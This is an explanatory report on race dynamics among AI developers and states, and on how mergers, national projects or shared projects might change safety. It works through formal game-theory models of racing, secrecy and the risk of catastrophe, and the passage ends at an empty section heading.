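# Race Dynamics and the Pooling of Resources to Build Transformative AI

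## Who is racing, and what it means to pool resources

Race dynamics are the pressures on organisations when each wants to build a powerful technology before the others do. In artificial intelligence (AI), that technology is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the economy and the balance of power between states would rival those of the industrial revolution. Frontier projects are best placed to build it. These are organisations, or groups acting as one, that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability in the world. Pooling means combining money, computing power, staff, data or research findings that separate actors previously held.

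Cost alone gives projects a reason to pool resources. Developing a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If the trend holds, the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a frontier model costs about forty times as much as one built three years earlier, so an actor with a fixed budget soon has to find partners or drop out.

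Rivalry is another reason to pool resources, since gaining a partner may also remove a rival. The effect on safety is much less obvious. Pooling changes how many projects are in the race, how far apart they are, and how much outsiders can see of them, and any of these changes could make a project more or less careful.

### The racers in late 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main Chinese counterparts are Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI (GLM), ByteDance and MiniMax. The Chinese companies are separate businesses, not one state project. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes them as commercial rivals with different business models: Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from deploying systems for other firms, MiniMax earns roughly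 70% from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives Qwen away to bring customers to its cloud.

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. The best Chinese models trail by only a few months, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI cited in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article. The Cipher Brief piece puts the gap at two to three months, while Chinese researchers quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) described a gap of months or more.

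These figures are a rough guide to a project's lead, which is what matters in a race. The lead is the time the project could stand still before its closest rival caught up. The gap between published models can overstate or understate it. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have more capable systems internally than they offer to the public, so the true lead may be larger. A rival who can copy or steal results will catch up faster than one who has to rediscover them. The leading American company's closest rival is generally another American company.

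The American and Chinese governments both take part in the race, though neither yet runs a frontier project. In October 2026 President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World". China's leader, Xi Jinping, has pushed for an AI industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although it is unclear what that percentage measures.

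Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, but researchers use the term more narrowly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI far more capable than that.

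### Two races with different prizes

Companies compete for customers, capital and people. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) compare this competition to a winner-take-all market, in which the first to reach a key capability gets a disproportionate share of the rewards, including market share, the best staff and data, and a chance to set the standards that everyone else must follow. A company that loses such a race loses some, or perhaps all, of its money.

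States compete for power and for safety from each other. Clayton makes a defensive case for speed. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he said that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries and that coming first would put the country in a better position to deal with them. Rendall and colleagues recount that some writers argue whoever gets to superintelligence first could take over the world. Suspecting that this might be true is enough to make a government dread a rival's success.

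It is harder to tell what China wants from being first. Xi has said that AI will determine whether the country can compete globally, and Mint reports that a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. But much of Chinese policy aims to spread AI through the economy, and some researchers think the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that story to companies that stand to gain from it.

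The two races also differ in whether a higher authority can set rules for the competitors. Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely by skimping on safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who refuse untested drugs, courts that award damages, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. Part of this pressure works as a common rule, a limit that binds every project in the race at once, as opposed to one project's own restraint. A government can impose a common rule on the companies in its territory, but the United States and China would have to agree to one, since nobody can impose it on them.

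So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. In September 2026 Trump and Xi decided to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

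The strategic race between states and the commercial race between companies intensify each other. A government that wants to beat a foreign rival has a motive to regulate its companies lightly, and a company that wants fewer rules can point to the foreign rival. Rendall and colleagues observe that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground. The strategic race can therefore weaken the only authority able to impose common rules on the commercial race.

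### Four forms of pooling

The loosest form of pooling is a partnership in which companies share capital and chips but stay separate. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models. This gave OpenAI computing power it could not have bought alone, in exchange for Microsoft's use of the results. Such alliances have since multiplied. They speed up the partners but do not necessarily reduce the number of competitors, because each partner can still back another project or build its own.

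A merger goes further and combines two projects into one. In April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under a single head. Both already belonged to the same parent company, which made merging them easier than merging OpenAI and Anthropic would be. The aims would be the same in either case: one set of priorities, one stock of chips, and one fewer rival.

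In a government-led national project, the state supplies money, direction or legal authority. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, referring to the programme that built the first atomic bombs. No such programme exists yet. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which combines government laboratories' data and computers for scientific research, has a narrower purpose. A project is centralised if no other project in its country or alliance may train frontier models. A government could instead fund a large national project and let private companies continue their own, which would add a competitor to the race.

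Several states could also share a project. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, modeled on the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans. These American plans of 1946 would have given an international authority control of the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on terms, and the authority was never created. A shared AI project is also still only a proposal. It is the only one of the four forms that could end the race between states, and it could do so only if the main rivals joined. China would see a project shared only among the United States and its allies as a larger American project.

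### Secrecy

Pooling tends to bring secrecy with it, for reasons that have to do with theft, surprise and law.

The most obvious risk of pooling is theft, because a single spy can steal the best findings of several actors if they are kept in one place. Separate companies already face this threat. In the autumn of 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and product plans. Clayton, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, saw the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not say that a state was behind it.

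Surprise matters because a rival who learns that a pooled project is close to success can speed up, form its own pool or, in the worst case, attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would soon gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that a government would do so against a nuclear power over AI, but they don't rule it out. A project that fears these responses has reason to hide its progress, as does one that wants to present the world with an accomplished fact.

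State involvement brings classification, so staff need security clearances and may break the law by discussing their work with outside colleagues. This applies to safety findings too, unless somebody decides to release them.

Companies that don't pool resources are secretive too. Bengio and colleagues write that developers disclose little about their training data in order to protect intellectual property, stay ahead of competitors and keep models secure, and in some cases to conceal questionable practices such as using unlicensed material. High costs make the problem worse because few outside researchers can afford to repeat the work and check it.

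Pooling can also happen in the open. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone may download and build on, and Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Secrecy seems to come from rivalry over something that others could take. Pooling gives rivals more to compete over, and a state partner adds the legal means to enforce secrecy. But Rendall and colleagues find that AI in 2026 is still far from the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

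### Why a close rival makes care expensive

Safety effort is the time, computing power and staff that a project devotes to lowering the risk of disaster rather than to building transformative AI sooner. Some work does both, since customers also want models that follow instructions. The difficulty comes from safety work that doesn't speed up the project, such as extra months of testing or stopping a training run because something looks wrong.

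Suppose project A needs another twelve months to reach its goal and project B needs eighteen. A has a lead of six months. It can spend five of them on testing and still finish first. Now suppose B needs only thirteen months. The same five months of testing cost A the same in salaries and chips, but they now also cost it first place. (The numbers are invented, and real projects know neither their own finishing date nor their rival's.)

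Grey and Segerie describe what happens when every company reasons this way. One company cuts its testing to release sooner. This improves its prospects and worsens its competitors', so they cut their testing too. All end up in roughly the same positions as before, with less safety than any of them wanted. If no company can now gain by changing its own choice alone, for example by restoring its tests, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, which is stable but can be bad for everyone in it.

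How much risk a team will take also depends on how much it minds losing. Formal models of the race call this enmity and measure it from 0 (the team does not mind a rival's success) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A company that loses to a competitor it respects might be near 0. An official who accepts a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, because falling behind seems even worse, belongs at the other end. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang imagine such an official in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

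Other models track how risk accumulates over time. They use the hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month gives a risk of about 11% over a year. A developer that raises the hazard by moving fast keeps the profit from being early, while much of the possible harm would fall on other people. The hazard externality is the part of this added risk that others bear. A purely self-interested developer will ignore it, even if perfectly informed about the danger.

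A developer with a larger lead can take more care without being overtaken, and pooling resources may be a way to gain that lead. If an American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and four months ahead of the best Chinese project, a merger of all the American projects would leave the Chinese project as the nearest rival, about four months behind. The lead might grow further if the merged project worked faster. The merged project could use its lead for pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than it could so that safety work can catch up.

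Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard partly because it could then "cash in" some of its lead on safety work at the critical moment. Chan made a loosely similar point about current diplomacy in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, suggesting that Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China.

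The argument depends on two conditions. First, the lead has to last, and it won't if the rival responds by pooling its own resources or steals the results. Second, whoever controls the project has to want to use the lead for safety, since a government could just as well use it to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US administration meets this second condition, because in their view it has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

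### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has yet watched a race to transformative AI from start to finish, so the evidence is indirect.

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether more competitors or better information about them would lead teams to take greater risks. They are good at exposing gaps in an argument. They don't establish whether real laboratories meet the assumptions, and a probability of disaster calculated from such a model is not a forecast.

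In experiments and simulation games, researchers stage races and record what participants choose. This can reveal behaviour that a model of perfectly rational players leaves out, but no participant has a country or a fortune at stake. Historical projects such as the atomic bomb programme had real stakes and secrecy, but there are few of them, they involved different technologies, and historians still argue about why their leaders made the decisions they did.

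The actions of AI companies and governments provide the most direct evidence on the question, but the record is short, and much of it comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. When a laboratory cuts its testing after a rival's release, outsiders often cannot tell whether it did so because of the rival or because the tests had stopped being useful. Arguments for and against particular projects draw on all of this material, and their strength depends on their assumptions, especially about how long a lead would last and what its owner would do with it.

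## Models of rival teams: hostility, numbers and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of an AI race that many later models build on. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and it lets readers calculate the risk from close rivals. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

The race has n teams. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team also picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Losing teams do no damage, however careless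 they were.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity.

The value of μ determines how much capability matters relative to precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, differences in capability are usually much larger than that, so recklessness rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its precautions.

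Cutting safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, but makes winning worth less. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three states of knowledge.

### What the teams know

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013 the three researchers thought that people working on AI were roughly in this position, since they knew their budgets and staff but not how hard the problem was.

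Because the teams all know the same thing, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team now cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, es. The gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ. The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now more likely to fail. That cost is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

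s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Enmity lowers safety because it raises the value of winning. Extra teams lower it because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so gives up less by being careless.

In the private case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. A strong team will probably win whatever it does, so it has little to gain from cutting corners and a lot to lose. A weak team is in the opposite position. In equilibrium

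s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

In the public case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and what matters is the gap between the top two teams, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, which would make victory worth less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gives up as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can afford exactly that much safety:

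s = Δ/e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With maximum enmity and a gap of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety of 0.25 and the world faces a 75% chance of disaster.

### Five teams become two

The model handles merging more directly than other forms of pooling, because merging lowers n. The table shows the risk of disaster for a merger of five teams into two, with μ = 2 and e = 1. Its last column shows the risk for five teams that stay separate but dislike each other half as much. These figures are not in the paper but were calculated from its formulas, using arbitrary values of μ and e.

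| What teams know | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 45% |

With no information, five teams choose a safety level of 2/5, and two teams choose 2/2, which is full safety and so carries no risk. The parameter values are only just high enough for two teams to choose full safety. At μ = 1.5, they would run a 25% risk.

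With private information, the winner among five teams has an average capability of 1.67, and its safety is its capability divided by 5. The winner among two teams has a lower average capability, 1.33, but the divisor is only 2. With public information, merging helps by widening the average gap between the top two teams, from a third with five teams to two thirds with two. The risk with two teams is 42% instead of 33% because leads beyond 1 add no safety, so a leader that is 1.5 ahead is no safer than one that is 1 ahead.

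The last column shows that lowering enmity can reduce risk almost as much as merging. When capabilities are public, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%, while merging cuts it to 42%. A merger may also change enmity. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 merge into two national projects whose governments fear each other, and enmity rises to 1, the risk falls only from 45% to 42% in the public case and from 44% to 33% in the private case. Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, alongside building trust and sharing discoveries. That is plausible for the teams inside a merger, but the model doesn't cover how a merger looks to those left outside.

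Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study a way of lowering enmity without merging teams. Under a Windfall Clause, firms promise to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. A losing firm then gets some benefit from the winner's success, and so has less reason to fear it. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the firms value donated money at 60% of money they keep, effective enmity drops from 1 to 0.625. By the formula for the public case, the risk with five teams falls from 67% to 52%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the obvious weakness, which is enforcement. A firm that has just won such a race may be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

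### Why knowing more can make things worse

The paper's most surprising result is that letting teams know their own capability, or every team's, can increase the risk and never reduces it.

A team with no information must choose a single level of safety for every position it might be in, including the many where cutting corners would not help. With information, it can cut corners only where doing so is to its advantage. The effect is clearest when capability matters a lot. With two teams, μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is zero with no information, 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

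The figures of 1.3% and 9.7% differ because the winner is less often reckless when capabilities are private. In that case the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

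When enmity (e) and μ are both low, it can be slightly safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. For five teams with μ and e both at 0.5, the risk of disaster is high either way, at 83% if capabilities are public and 86% if they are private.

Private information also produces the only case in which more teams are safer. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, so a merger would increase the risk. But at that level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5% with either number of teams. A government could not easily use this effect by splitting up a project because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, the new teams would have to forget what they knew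 about each other.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging projects to keep their progress secret where enmity or capability is high. They add in a footnote that secrecy interferes with building the trust teams need to agree on something better than the equilibrium. Rendall and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to have a serious public debate about the dangers. The formulas include neither drawback, so the case for secrecy is weaker than the model's results imply.

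The effect of secrecy also depends on what is kept secret. In this model, information means knowing how strong a rival is, which doesn't make anyone stronger. Publishing research findings can, because rivals can use them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead and the reason to race disappears. Real releases are late and incomplete, as Gan points out, but hiding a team's capability and hiding its findings could still have opposite effects on risk.

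### What the merger example takes for granted

The formulas give each merged team a new random capability from the same range as before, as if three laboratories together were no stronger than one. If a merged team is instead as capable as its best member, and the five teams split into a group of three and a group of two, the average gap between the groups falls from 0.67 to 0.5 and the public-case risk rises from 42% to 53%. The merger still lowers the risk, but by less than the formulas imply.

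If pooling makes teams stronger, which teams pool matters more than how many are left. Suppose a leader is 0.8 ahead of several separate rivals, with e = 1. It chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If the rivals merge and close the gap to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%, even though there are fewer teams. To treat this properly, a model needs to divide a fixed stock of resources among the teams, as some later ones do.

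The model also simplifies by having each team choose its level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class it among static games, in which players make once-and-for-all decisions. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams repeatedly trimming their precautions in response to one another, but they model only the end point of this process. Real laboratories can raise their precautions when the danger looks closer, or slow down on condition that others do the same. However, a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead during a pause before anyone responds.

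The assumption most favourable to a single project is that a lone team is perfectly safe. With no rival, a team gains nothing by cutting safety, so it chooses full safety (s = 1), which makes disaster impossible. This result follows from the model's set-up and is not evidence that real monopolies are safe. A real monopolist might be impatient, overconfident or unable to make the technology safe.

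In Gan's model, three laboratories that follow a common rule, set to maximise their joint payoff, still face a 4.1% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% when they race. The risk remains because running and training powerful systems carries some danger at any speed, and the laboratories still prefer to finish sooner. Neither number is a forecast, because the 75% is a scenario input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As in the older model, coordination lowers the risk, but in Gan's model it does not guarantee safety.

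Finally, in the model all the teams dislike each other equally, which is a poor description of a race in which American companies compete both with one another and with Chinese ones. The reasoning for the public case extends easily to unequal enmity. Each rival limits the leader's safety to the leader's gap over that rival divided by that rival's enmity, and the lowest limit applies.

In an invented example, an American company is 0.2 ahead of a domestic competitor with an enmity of 0.3, and 0.5 ahead of a foreign project with an enmity of 0.9. Competition with the domestic company limits the leader's safety to 0.67, and competition with the foreign project limits it to 0.56. Merging the two American companies removes the nearest rival but leaves the lower limit in place, so the leader is no safer than before unless the merger also widens the gap with the foreign project. A national merger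 therefore improves safety most when domestic rivalry is the main limit on it, and does little by itself when the main pressure is fear of a foreign rival.

### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This makes a close race dangerous, because even a tiny cut in safety can change who wins. The outcome of real research is usually less certain.

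Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck into the race. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. As before, each has a random capability and chooses a level of safety, and its performance is capability minus safety. A disaster is equally bad for both states, whichever of them causes it. What is new is that better performance only makes victory more likely. If the performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

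e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose one state's performance is 0.2 better than the other's. At m = 1 it wins 55% of the time, at m = 6 it wins 77% of the time, and at m = 20 it wins 98% of the time. As m grows without limit, the public case turns back into the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

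Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. If two states know they are equally capable and have the same safety, and one cuts its own by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% at m = 10, but only to 55% at m = 2. The equilibrium safety for such a pair is 2/(m × enmity). With an enmity of 0.9, this is 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.44 at m = 5. Once m falls below about 2.2, even these hostile, evenly matched states choose full safety, because cutting it would improve their chances too little.

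Emery-Xu and colleagues think that m is low in young fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Nobody has measured m for AI. To the extent that each new frontier model is a larger version of the last, m is high and the race is decisive. Believing that the race is decisive would be enough to produce the same behaviour. They therefore warn against hype, because unfounded confidence that progress is fast and certain can push states to cut corners they otherwise would not.

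They also drop the assumption that a loser does no harm. AI rivals train and test systems as they go, so any of them might cause an accident. When the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, with an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, each state chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted (assuming the latter level is below the maximum). Part of the outcome now depends on the rival's care, so a state's own care has less effect. The 2013 model therefore omits an argument for merging, which is that a merger leaves fewer separate projects that could go wrong and fewer that can rely on somebody else's caution.

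### When openness helps and when it hurts

In this model, revealing capabilities can either increase or reduce safety. If states discover that they are far apart, both can be careful because the laggard has little hope of winning. If they discover that they are close, they cut safety drastically to get in front.

Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At low decisiveness, closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, so the benefit of warning off weak laggards outweighs the danger of close races, but at high decisiveness the close races matter more. The extra danger can be small, though. With the same μ and enmity, if the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49%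 whether capabilities are public or private.

As in the older model, having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. But a government can hardly choose to have no information, since it already knows what its own laboratories can do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind, and rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness about Soviet weakness might have prevented that build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the two sides were close and set off the space race.

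These cases show the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and other examples might fit less well. Also, the danger in the missile race came mostly from the weapons themselves, whereas the model is about accidents from careless development.

Moving AI development into classified national projects would make it harder for each side to see the other's progress. On this model, that would be a mistake if one side were far ahead or if luck played a large part, because a laggard that can't see how far behind it is may take risks that gain it nothing. Secrecy might reduce risk if the projects were close and the race decisive, with little left to luck. The gap of a few months between American and Chinese models suggests a close race, if published models are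 a fair guide.

Emery-Xu and colleagues take the state of information as given, so nobody in their model decides to publish, bluff or spy. This matters because, as Khrushchev's boast shows, states that can choose what to reveal will reveal what suits them, and their rivals will discount what they reveal.

### How bad disaster is compared with defeat

Both models limit how much worse a disaster can be than losing. At an enmity of 1, disaster and losing are equally bad, so fear of disaster alone gives a state no reason to hold back.

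*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, removes this limit. In its model, two states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or to race, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be any size. The formula for luck is much like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues use.

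In the paper's formulas, the outcome for two equal states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale) depends heavily on C. If C is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing, so the problem becomes one of trust. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. On these assumptions, a government that thinks losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as victory would be good should pause even if its rival carries on.

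A larger lead can restrain the leader without restraining the laggard. If one state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it will match a pause by its rival even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond the loss of the prize. But the laggard will match a pause by the leader only if C is at least about 3.6, because the pause is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. It is a problem for the hope that a well-resourced project could use its lead to slow down, because slowing down encourages the laggard to speed up. Roussel and colleagues also conjecture, in line with Armstrong and colleagues, that uncertainty about who is ahead would make pausing easier to sustain. They have not derived this, and the results on decisiveness suggest that it would not hold everywhere.

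Another model of when states deploy risky technologies, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, gives a further reason to be careful about wide leads. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will deploy the technology to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Pooling that widens one side's lead could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the other side fears losing and whether it is still capable enough to take that risk.

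## Models of pooled resources and development speed

Two economic models from 2026 examine what happens when firms divide a limited stock of chips and staff, and how many months a race cuts from development time. The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves both questions open. In both 2026 models, having fewer competitors makes a race slower and safer, but the models differ on the effect of extra resources.

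### Dividing a fixed stock

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build AGI, meaning systems that match or beat humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. This catastrophe, which the paper calls doom, hurts every firm regardless of which one causes it.

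If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This is an argument for pooling, because a merger makes the industry more careful even if it adds no chips.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe their model as the static game of Armstrong and colleagues with market structure added. A small version, which is not from the paper and uses invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together and gives the same main results.

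Each of N firms has resources R and spends a share φ of them on speed. A firm reaches AGI at a rate of Rφ a year, and its AGI causes doom with probability φ. The first firm to build safe AGI gets 1 and the others get 0, but every firm gets −1 if doom occurs. Firms discount the future at r = 10% a year.

Winning is worth 1 − 2φ to a firm, because it gains 1 with probability 1 − φ and loses 1 with probability φ. Buying more speed also makes the firm's own AGI more dangerous, which costs it another 2φ per unit of speed. That leaves 1 − 4φ. But a firm that wins now also gives up its place in the race, with whatever that place was worth. In the Nash equilibrium the two are equal:

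1 − 4φ = Rφ(1 − (N + 1)φ) / (r + NRφ).

The right side of the equation is the value to a firm of being in the race, including its chances of winning and its exposure to disasters caused by any firm. The table gives solutions to the equation for a fixed industry stock, NR = 1, divided among different numbers of firms.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of doom | Average wait for AGI | Expected value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
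|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years | +0.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years | +0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 3.7 years | −0.13 |

Unlike the lone team in the 2013 model, a lone firm accepts some risk here (14%), because it is impatient.

### Racing at a loss

The last column of the table turns negative when there are more than three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their model. Firms expect to gain from AGI in markets below that size and to lose in larger ones, where they still race.

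Firms race despite expecting a loss because quitting is worse. In the five-firm example, each firm expects to lose about 0.09 by racing. If one firm quit and the others carried on as before, it would expect to lose about 0.19, since it could no longer win but would still suffer in any disaster. In an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

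This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. But their behavior doesn't show that they are in this position, because someone who thought AGI was a good bet in their own hands and a bad one in a rival's would act in much the same way.

The critical number of firms depends on how bad doom is. In the small version of the model, it is 2 + 1/D, where D is a firm's loss from doom, measured against a prize of 1. If doom is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the critical number is 2.1, so three firms are too many.

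Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average. It also makes AGI less likely to end in doom below the critical size, and more likely above it. In the small version of the model, doubling every firm's resources cuts the risk from 22.1% to 21.4% with two firms, leaves it at 25% with three, and raises it from 27.3% to 27.8% with five.

These changes are small, but the reason for their direction matters for pooling. When every firm has more resources, the race ends sooner. If firms expect to gain from its end, staying in the race becomes more valuable, and they have less reason to gamble on winning immediately. If they expect to lose from it, staying in the race becomes less valuable, and a quick win becomes more attractive.

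### Mergers, limits and a careful newcomer

Pooling usually leaves fewer firms, each with more resources. In this model, a merger can bring the number of firms below the critical size, where extra chips reduce risk instead of increasing it. Dziuda describes a similar policy that would limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability.

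A limit on computing power therefore does not always improve safety. When many firms are racing, it slows them all down and lowers the risk. When there are few firms, it still delays AGI but can leave them with too little computing power to devote to safety. If a government capped chips and encouraged mergers at the same time, one policy might partly undo the other.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider commitment devices, which bind a firm to a slower and safer course. If rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. In the small version, rivals slow down because losing to a careful firm is less likely to mean losing everything, so they have less need to win. The commitment is hard to make believable, since each firm would still like to speed up once the others have slowed down.

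The fourth policy is a public project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, it could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. This is surprising because a public project adds a competitor, and competition makes the race dangerous. In the small version of the model, a newcomer makes the others more careful only if they would rather lose to it than continue their existing race. It therefore has to be very careful or share its gains with them. A government project that aimed mainly to beat a foreign rival would probably not meet this condition.

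According to the paper, each of the four policies can improve welfare in some environments. To know which environment applies, a government would need to know whether the present race is above or below the critical size, which depends on how bad the firms think doom would be for them. Foreign firms also count towards the size of the race, so a merger of American companies reduces it by less than it seems to policymakers in Washington.

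### What a month of delay is worth

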